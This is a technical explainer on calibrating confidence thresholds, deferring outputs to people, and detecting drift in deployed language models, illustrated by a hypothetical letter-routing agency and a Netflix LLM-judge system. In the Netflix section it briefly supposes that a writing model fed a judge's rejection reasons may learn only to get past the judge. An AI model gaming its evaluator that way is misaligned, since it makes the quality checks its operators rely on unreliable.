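On average, the error rate among accepted outputs can exceed the limit by only a small amount. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed case with 25 labels and a limit of 20%, where the average error rate can be calculated exactly. A published rule for choosing the threshold, which already included a small safety margin, gave a rate of 20.8%. But an organisation sets its threshold from a single sample, where the excess can be much larger.

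### Testing thresholds from the strictest down

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test. In the version that suits the agency best, the steps are:

1. Choose a limit for the error rate among accepted outputs and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. The agency chooses the clerks' 5% as the limit, and a risk of 5%.
2. List the thresholds from strictest to most generous, without looking at the labels.
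3. At the first threshold, count the accepted outputs in the labelled sample and the wrong ones among them, and calculate the exact one-sided 95% upper bound.
4. If the bound is within the limit, go on to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The agency's first four thresholds pass, with bounds of 4.7%, 2.4%, 3.0% and 4.0%. The fifth fails, with a bound of 6.9%, so the agency accepts 90% of letters.

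This procedure needs no correction for testing several thresholds. It can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Bonferroni's correction would also be valid, but stricter. With it, the agency's result at 90% coverage would still pass if the list had six thresholds, but not if it had ten.

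The order creates a weakness at the strict end. If the 100 safest letters had included two errors, the bound would have been 6.2% and the procedure would have stopped without accepting anything. It's better to start at a threshold that accepts plenty of labelled outputs. In a test on images, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25. The procedure can also start at several points on the list and divide the risk among them.

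The number of labels needed depends mostly on the error-rate limit. Even with no errors, a threshold must accept at least 59 labelled outputs to pass at a limit of 5%, and 149 at a limit of 2%. If the true error rate at 90% coverage is 2.2%, the threshold for that coverage has about an 80% chance of passing at a limit of 5% with a sample of 400, provided the stricter thresholds pass. At a limit of 3%, the same chance would require roughly 3,000 accepted outputs with labels.

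The guarantee covers accepted letters as a whole, so some kinds of letter can have a higher error rate. All 8 errors among the agency's unflagged letters were in the 70 that made several requests, an error rate of 11% for that group. Sending every letter with several requests to a clerk would cut coverage to about 72%, and at that error rate the extra review would barely be worth it.

### A guarantee that holds on average

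Conformal risk control is a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it for losses that can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. The share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong is a loss of this kind, since accepting more letters can never reduce it. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) controls the same quantity for language models that abstain. With n labelled outputs, the method picks the most generous threshold for which:

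(accepted outputs that are wrong + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next output is wrong. With a limit of 2.5%, the agency would again accept 90% of letters, because 9/401 is 2.2%. Accepting 95% would give 19/401, or 4.7%, which is over the limit.

The method keeps the average error within the limit over repeated labelled samples, so the threshold chosen from any one sample may produce an error above the limit. Learn then Test limits how often that happens. The error is also measured as a share of all letters, not just the accepted ones, so if the agency accepted only a quarter of its letters, up to 10% of those accepted could be wrong without breaking a limit of 2.5%.

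The formula doesn't work for the error rate among accepted outputs, which can go up or down as coverage grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to such cases by measuring how much the result changes when one labelled example is removed. On an image-recognition test with 1,000 labels, the uncorrected method fell just short of the 90% accuracy target and needed a correction of only 0.6 points. Learn then Test was more conservative and accepted fewer images.

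Both methods assume that labelled and future outputs come from the same population. Conformal risk control requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that they are independent draws. If December's letters are harder than those in the audit sample, neither guarantee applies to them.

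### Judges that abstain

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used fixed-order testing to decide when to trust a judge. The judges chose the better of two summaries, and the target was for them to agree with the majority of human annotators on at least 90% of the pairs they judged. To measure confidence, the researchers prompted each judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. A cheap judge went first. If it wasn't confident enough, the pair went to a stronger judge, and if the strongest wasn't confident either, the system abstained.

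The researchers set the thresholds on 500 labelled pairs, allowed a 10% risk of missing the target, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepted if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold that looked good enough on the labels | 57.7% | 47.5% |
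| Three judges, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Thresholds that looked good enough on the labelled pairs missed the target more than half the time, even with 500 labels. The tested thresholds met the target about as often as guaranteed, with only slightly lower coverage. The three judges covered 63.2% of pairs from chatbot conversations and met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs. The guarantee also held when the labelled pairs and the test pairs came from different chatbots, which is encouraging, though this is only one kind of change.

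These judges are old, and newer ones would probably cover more. The results still show how much can go wrong when a team picks a threshold without testing it.

### Deferral experiments from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested threshold methods on three sets of questions, with a limit of 20% on the error rate among accepted answers. Their own method starts from a threshold that separate labels have shown to be safe and then extends it. With Qwen2.5-32B, it accepted 77.5% of answers to common-sense questions, of which 7.8% were wrong. This was very cautious, because accepting practically all the answers would have kept the error rate at 16.0%, still within the limit. On trivia questions, the method accepted 39.0% of answers with an error rate of 10.4%, while the uncorrected rule accepted 63.8% with an error rate of 20.2%, slightly over the limit. Learn then Test accepted more answers than the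 new method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so it remains a good default.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two thresholds to send easy questions to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to people. With a 5% limit on the whole system's error rate, average error rates on five benchmarks were between 3.3% and 4.5%, and costs were 46% to 86% lower than if people had answered every question. The savings depend on the price of a human answer, which the researchers set equal to the price of the longest answer a model could write. They also used the benchmarks' correct answers in place of human ones, which amounts to assuming that people never make mistakes.

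Sending only low-confidence outputs to people misses the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech. When language models supplied the training labels, 11% to 39% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% when people supplied them.

### When the reviewers are wrong

Deferral helps only if the second reader does better than the model on the deferred cases. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), one model was right 94.1% of the time. Combined accuracy fell to 92.9% when its least confident 10% of answers were passed to a larger model that was weaker at the task.

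People are usually better than that, but they often find deferred cases hard too. Jung and colleagues found that annotators agreed with the majority view 90.2% of the time on pairs the judges accepted and 81.5% of the time on pairs they didn't. The clerks' 5% error rate on ordinary letters may therefore be too low for flagged ones. The table shows how much this matters. In every case, there are about 400 errors a month among the accepted letters.

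| What clerks do with the 2,000 flagged letters | Errors that remain among them | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Route all of them correctly | 0 | 2.0% |
| Misroute 5% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Misroute 15% | 300 | 3.5% |
| See the model's answers and leave half its mistakes | 571 | 4.9% |

In the last case, the system is hardly more accurate than clerks working alone. Relying too much on a machine's answer is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A review screen with one button to approve and a long form to change the department would encourage the same behaviour.

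Seeing suggestions may not even save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which people who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them but worked no faster. Scoring models against the resulting labels raised the score for some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency should not measure the model's error rate using decisions by clerks who saw the model's answers.

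Hiding the model's answer from the person who reviews a case seems to help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, using wildlife conservation data, that people became significantly more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred a case but did not see its prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding doubtful predictions partly protected clinicians from the model's mistakes. However, clinicians who knew that it had abstained made more false negative errors, possibly because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

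The agency can reduce that risk by mixing some accepted letters into the clerks' queue without marking them. It can measure the clerks' own errors by having other people independently label a random sample of the deferred letters. If the clerks misrouted 20 of 200 such letters, their error rate on deferred letters would be between about 7% and 15%, which is precise enough to replace the guesses in the table.

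## Detecting drift after deployment

All the agency's figures describe one month's letters. After deployment, the letters may change, the supplier may update the model or the judge, and the agency may reorganise its departments. Drift is any such change. The agency wants an alarm when the error rate rises, few false alarms, and a way to find the cause.

### Four kinds of change

Drift can affect the inputs, the deployed model, the judge or the error rate. Citizens notice only the error rate, but measuring it requires people to keep labelling outputs. The agency can check for the other changes automatically. The table shows which checks respond to which changes. An anchor set is a fixed set of human-labelled outputs that the judge rescores at regular intervals.

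| What the agency checks | Different letters | New model version | New judge version | Higher error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, language and topic of the letters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model's answers to fixed test prompts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Judge's verdicts on an anchor set | No | No | Yes | No |
| Judge's flag rate on new outputs | Often | Often | Often | Usually |
| Human labels on new random outputs | Only if errors change | Only if errors change | No | Yes, with enough labels |

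The flag rate alone can't show what has changed, because almost any change affects it. It would rise from 10.5% to about 13.3% if the model's error rate went from 8% to 12%, but also if the error rate stayed at 8% and the judge's false positive rate went from 4.9% to 7.9%.

### Why a change in the letters proves little

With this many letters, even an unimportant change is statistically significant. If parking letters go from 10% to 11% of the mail, the difference is more than three standard errors, but the model may still route parking letters well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful only if it raises the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. They argue that other shifts should not trigger an alarm, because false alarms lead to needless delays and retraining.

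A change in the mix of letters can raise or lower the overall error rate even if the model performs the same on each kind of letter. In the audit sample, the model misrouted 3.3% of letters with one request and 22% of those with several. At those rates, the overall error rate would drop to about 6% if the share of letters with several requests fell from 25% to 15%, and would reach 12% if that share rose to 46%.

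Errors can also rise while the letters stay the same. If complaints about damp make up 4% of the mail and the agency reassigns them from housing to environmental health, the model's answers to them immediately become wrong, and the error rate rises from 8% to 12%. The judge will keep accepting the old answers until somebody updates the rule in its prompt, and the labels in the anchor set will also be out of date.

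### Silent changes to the model

A supplier can alter a model without changing its name, for example by switching to a compressed version that costs less to run. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect this. They send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. They then use the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens, which some suppliers return with the reply. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the supplier's computers process different users' requests together, so the researchers average them over many requests and compare the averages from before and after a given moment.

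In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer answers.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (each one supplier's access point to one model) hourly for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's, and reported a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

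The researchers had no way to confirm the 37. Of the four suppliers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it regularly made changes. The method also works only where suppliers return the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many suppliers, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned them.

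Silent changes can also be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. The paper's detection method needs only the text of the replies. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should always give its first choice, but on these prompts tiny rounding differences can determine which of the two tokens it gives. Even a small change to the model will usually break the tie, so that repeated requests return the same token every time.

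The researchers find border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They found at least one for about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a trial that began before this search, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, usually with five border inputs each, and found lasting changes on eight. In one case, the supplier's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year on average.

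Both methods can show that a model has changed, but the change may not affect the task. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the supplier turned tokens into text. After an alarm, the agency should run the model again on the 400 letters in its audit sample. This requires no new labels if labellers recorded the right department for each letter. Suppose the new version misroutes 20 letters that the old one got right, and fixes 6 that the old one got wrong. Errors rise from 32 to 46. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Two separate samples of 400 would give much weaker evidence, because the letters would also differ.

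### Repeated checks on a small sample

The 400 old letters can't show how the model does on new ones, so the agency also needs fresh labels. Suppose it draws a new sample every week and tests whether the error rate has risen, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the error rate stays the same, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Allowing only a 0.1% risk each week would reduce that chance to about 5%, but the test would then miss most real increases.

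A monthly test has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but it can still miss real drift. Suppose people label 100 random outputs a month. If the error rate is 8%, a sample contains 13 or more errors 5.6% of the time and 14 or more 2.8% of the time, so the agency sets the alarm at 14. If the error rate then rises to 12%, a sample reaches 14 errors only 31% of the time. The chance that three months pass without an alarm is one in three, with an extra 800 misrouted letters in each month. If the error rate stays at 8%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is still 29%.

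The agency would need about 350 labels a month to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise in the first month. Adding the judge's verdicts with PPI would make 100 labels as informative as about 160 and raise the chance from 31% to roughly 50%.

### An alarm based on betting

An anytime-valid test lets the agency check the results after every label without exceeding its stated risk of a false alarm. One way to build such a test is to place imaginary bets against the claim that the error rate is still 8% or lower.

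The agency starts with $1. Before each new label, it stakes some of its money on the output being wrong, at odds that are fair if 8% of outputs are wrong. With x equal to 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − 0.08))

The agency has to choose λ, the size of the bet, before it sees the label. If λ is 0.543, each wrong output multiplies the money by 1.5 and each right one multiplies it by 0.957. At an error rate of 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957, which is 1, so the agency breaks even on average. At a lower error rate, it loses money on average. The money tends to grow once the error rate is above about 10%.

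The alarm goes off when the money reaches $20. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. Jean Ville published this result in 1939. It limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, however long the agency keeps monitoring and however often it checks.

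Here is an invented run in which the error rate rises from 8% to 12% after the first month.

| Month | Wrong outputs in 100 | The month multiplies the money by | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.43 | $0.43 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.60 | $1.11 |
| 3 | 13 | 4.07 | $4.53 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.66 | $7.51 |
| 5 | 14 | 6.38 | $47.91 |

The betting test raises an alarm in the fifth month. The monthly test would also have raised its first alarm then, because no earlier month had 14 errors. But the monthly test's risk of a false alarm keeps growing, while the betting test's never exceeds 5%. The betting test can also combine evidence from moderately bad months that aren't alarming individually.

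This test is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period. After a year with 8 errors in every 100 labels, less than a hundredth of a cent would be left. If the error rate then rose to 12%, the money would take more than another year to reach $20. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. This will eventually produce a false alarm, so the agency has to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms instead of a limit on the chance of ever having one.

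### Risk monitoring with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that tracks the average error rate since launch. It uses a labelled sample to calculate an upper bound on the error rate before launch. As new labels arrive, it calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since launch that is valid at every step. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. It allows for late labels and any pattern of drift in the error rate.

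An average since launch responds slowly, though. If the agency's error rate were 8% for a year and then jumped to 12%, the average would take another year to reach 10%. An agency that wants to notice a recent rise should restart the average regularly and allow for the extra chance of a false alarm that each restart adds.

### Monitoring without labels, and what it assumes

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted this test to work without new labels. They train a second model on an older labelled set to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Using other labelled examples, they choose a cut-off for flagging inputs so that most of those flagged have large errors. After deployment, they calculate the share of new inputs above the cut-off, subtract the share of false flags measured earlier, and raise an alarm if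 the result is too high.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags, meaning inputs that are flagged but have small errors, never make up a larger share of all inputs since launch than they did of the labelled set. If the agency used its judge this way, the share in the labelled set would be 18 out of 400 letters, or 4.5%. If December's letters then raised the judge's FPR to 9% while the model's accuracy stayed the same, the share would rise to about 8.3%, and the alarm could go off even though the model had not got worse. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic data.

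In tests on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Each version was scored against the same test run on the true errors, so the two versions had slightly different shifts to detect.

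The method was tested on US census data. A model for each state, trained on that state's 2014 records, predicted whether people in other states and later years earned over $50,000. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, with few false alarms, while the simpler version caught 1%. None of the tests involved language models.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for growing disagreement instead. The method trains a classifier whose last layer produces many slightly different versions of its answers. It measures how far the most extreme version differs from the average on familiar data, and gives a warning if the difference is unusually large on new data. This requires labelled training data and control over the model's last layer, so an agency that only sends prompts to a supplier's model can't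 use it. It would also miss a change like the one in the damp example, because the inputs and the answers stay the same.

### Adding a few labels at each step

Prediction-powered risk monitoring needs some fresh labels but makes no assumption about the automatic judge's quality. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain error counts in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with PPI estimates. In the paper's experiments, each step had one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. The judge scored all 16, and the labelled example was used to correct for the judge's bias. The method chose the weight λ for each step using only earlier steps, which keeps the estimates unbiased. They stay unbiased even if the judge changes between steps, because every step brings new labels.

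In the language-model experiment, a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions from several tests. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that a larger Qwen model had got wrong. The average error rate since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with step 530 when the test used only the labels. The alarm came earlier with a better automatic labeller, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

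The gain from adding the judge is modest, since 30 labels are about nine days' work at 100 labels a month. The alarm still came about 300 labels after the harder questions began, or three months at the agency's pace. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25% in most experiments, and allowing a lower risk would delay the alarm further. On an image task, the limit was crossed at step 600, and the alarm came at step 760 with their method and at step 800 with labels alone. A method that used no new labels gave no alarm during the run.

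### Telling a changed judge from a worse model

Many teams can't label outputs continuously, so they track the judge's scores and treat a fall as a sign that the product has got worse. A new version of the judge can also lower the scores. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses an anchor set to tell the two causes apart.

Li starts with a monitor for the product in which a cheap judge scores every item and a stronger judge scores a random 30%. The monitor combines the scores as PPI does, treating the stronger judge's scores as the truth, and uses a betting test to check for a fall in quality.

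Before monitoring begins, Li sets aside an anchor set of 200 items with human ratings and calculates the original judge's average gap on them. The gap is the judge's score minus the human rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. During monitoring, the current strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor after every five items in the main stream. A second set of betting tests checks whether the gap has moved up or down from the original average. The main dataset has human ratings of chatbot answers on five qualities, so there are ten bets, one in each direction for each quality. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 10%, the alarm goes off only when one of the ten bets reaches 100 times its starting money.

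The anchors and their human ratings never change, so a worse product can't affect the gap. If the gap moves, the judge has changed. The rule for finding the cause is:

- If neither test gives an alarm, the verdict is no drift.
- If the anchor test gives an alarm on its own, before the product monitor or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If the product monitor gives an alarm and the anchor test doesn't follow within that number of items, the verdict is that the product got worse.

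The waiting period, called the guard window, is necessary because a stricter judge lowers both the product's and the anchors' scores. If the product monitor is triggered first, the team needs to wait to see whether the anchors' scores also fall before concluding that the product got worse.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on average. The anchor test detected this in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. The lack of misattributions is weak evidence for the method, because the product monitor checks only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge can't cause a fall. On a second dataset, of summaries, the anchor test detected the new judge in 50 of 60 runs.

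A harder test kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly reported a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 10. With a window of 50, it made that mistake in 29 runs. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, it was right in all 120 runs with the longer window. In half the runs on each dataset, the product had also got worse, and Li counts "the judge changed" as correct for those. A team that gets this verdict therefore still has to check the product after measuring the new judge.

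Li also tried what the paper describes as standard industry practice, a z-test on recent anchor scores. A z-test measures how many standard errors an average is from its expected value. When run at the 5% level after every new score, the test gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing changed. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, it gave an alarm before the change.

The method needs enough anchor scores to work. With 50 anchors and one anchor score every 20 items, it detected the new Gemini version in only 7% of runs. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by a quarter of the scale. With so few anchor scores and a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

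A more basic limit is that an anchor set only shows whether the judge now scores the same outputs differently, so it can't detect when an unchanged judge does worse on new kinds of input. If December's letters raise the judge's FPR, its verdicts on the anchors will stay the same, and Li's rule will wrongly attribute the resulting change in scores to the deployed model. Only fresh human labels can reveal this mistake. The method can also miss a change that affects only a few kinds of item, because it pools all the anchors.

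The agency can use a simpler version, running the judge on all 400 audit outputs every week instead of scoring a few anchors at a time. At one cent per verdict, each run costs $4. It should first run the unchanged judge several times to see how much the verdicts vary between runs. Suppose that after an update the judge flags 60 of the 400 outputs instead of 42, including 25 of the 32 wrong ones. Its TPR is now 78% and its FPR is 9.5%, and the agency can use these rates without labelling anything more.

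### A judge in weekly use at Netflix

Few researchers have tested monitors in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside academic research, including vendors' own claims.

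*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one Netflix system in detail. The system used language models to write short explanations of why the service recommends a title, for example by comparing it with something the viewer has already watched. It produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to check.

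The team began with about 900 explanations that people had labelled pass or fail, with a written reason for each fail. Some came from the system itself, writing experts made up others to illustrate known faults, and a language model wrote borderline ones. About 54% were failures, a much higher share than in normal output, so that there would be enough bad examples to learn from. The judge's results on this set therefore don't measure the error rate of live explanations.

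Three judges each check one essential requirement, and Netflix keeps these requirements confidential. To tune a judge's written rubric, the team runs the judge on the labelled examples and gives its mistakes to another language model, which rewrites the rubric. A right verdict for the wrong reason also counts as a mistake. A further model finds such cases by comparing the judge's reasons with people's, and it matched human raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. The team repeats this process and keeps the rubric that scores best on separate validation examples. The score gives three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones, because viewers may see a bad explanation that gets through.

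Kong and colleagues compared this with tuning on wrong verdicts alone, on eight random splits of the data. Including the reasons helped the judge catch more bad explanations for two of the three requirements, though for one of those two the judge also rejected more good explanations. For the third, the original rubric was already nearly as good as it could be.

In use, the judges must approve each explanation before the system releases it. If they reject one, the system sends their reasons back to the model that wrote it, which tries again up to three times. If the last attempt also fails, the system drops the explanation. More than 75% eventually passed. In a trial with 1,000 explanations and four writing models, the three stronger models got at least 80% of the possible improvement within three or four retries. The weakest still had a pass rate below 50% after twelve retries.

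Retries also give a bad explanation more chances to get through. If a judge catches 75% of bad texts, as the agency's judge does with misrouted letters, and every draft for a title is bad, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four drafts will pass. This assumes that the judge's misses are independent. Netflix's writing model receives the judge's reasons for rejecting a draft, which may help it fix the fault or only help it get past the judge.

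Each week, people label about 300 explanations. The sample includes some that passed at once, some that passed after a revision and some that the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each one, and the majority verdict counts as the truth. The team then compares the judge and each rater with the majority on three measures, namely the share of bad explanations they reject, the share of good ones they pass, and how often they reject bad ones for the right reason. An alarm goes off if, on any measure:

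judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters reject 89%, 92% and 95% of the bad explanations. Their average is 92% and the standard deviation is 3 points, so the judge has to reject at least 86%, which is two standard deviations below the average. In a harder week, the raters might reject 81%, 92% and 97%. The average is then 90%, but the standard deviation is 8 points and the minimum falls to about 74%. The minimum is meant to fall in such weeks, because the judge shouldn't fail for struggling with cases that people also find difficult. However, one careless rater can also lower the minimum enough to hide a real decline in the judge. With only three or so raters, the standard deviation is also very uncertain.

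The team applies the rule to the whole sample and separately to new titles, where it expects drift to appear first. After an alarm, the team would retune the rubric on the enlarged set of labels, and people would review the new version before deployment. The team keeps the old rubric in case it needs to revert to it.

The rule raised no alarms during the five-week trial. The judge may have been stable, or the rule may have been too insensitive to detect a change. Kong and colleagues don't estimate how large a decline the rule would detect, or how often it would give a false alarm over a year of weekly checks. They acknowledge that live drift has never triggered the retuning process, and that a few months of experiments can't show how well it would work as conditions change over several years.

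The trial involved tens of millions of viewers. Those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and the number of sessions in which people found something to play rose by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so this is evidence that the explanations were useful, but it can't show how much the judge contributed. The paper also doesn't give the share of displayed explanations that people judged to be bad, although the team could estimate it by weighting the weekly labels to match the live mix.

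Reading the weekly samples turned up problems that the alarm rule missed. Some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every requirement but were still confusing. When a problem recurs, the experts revise the guidelines for the raters and the judge.
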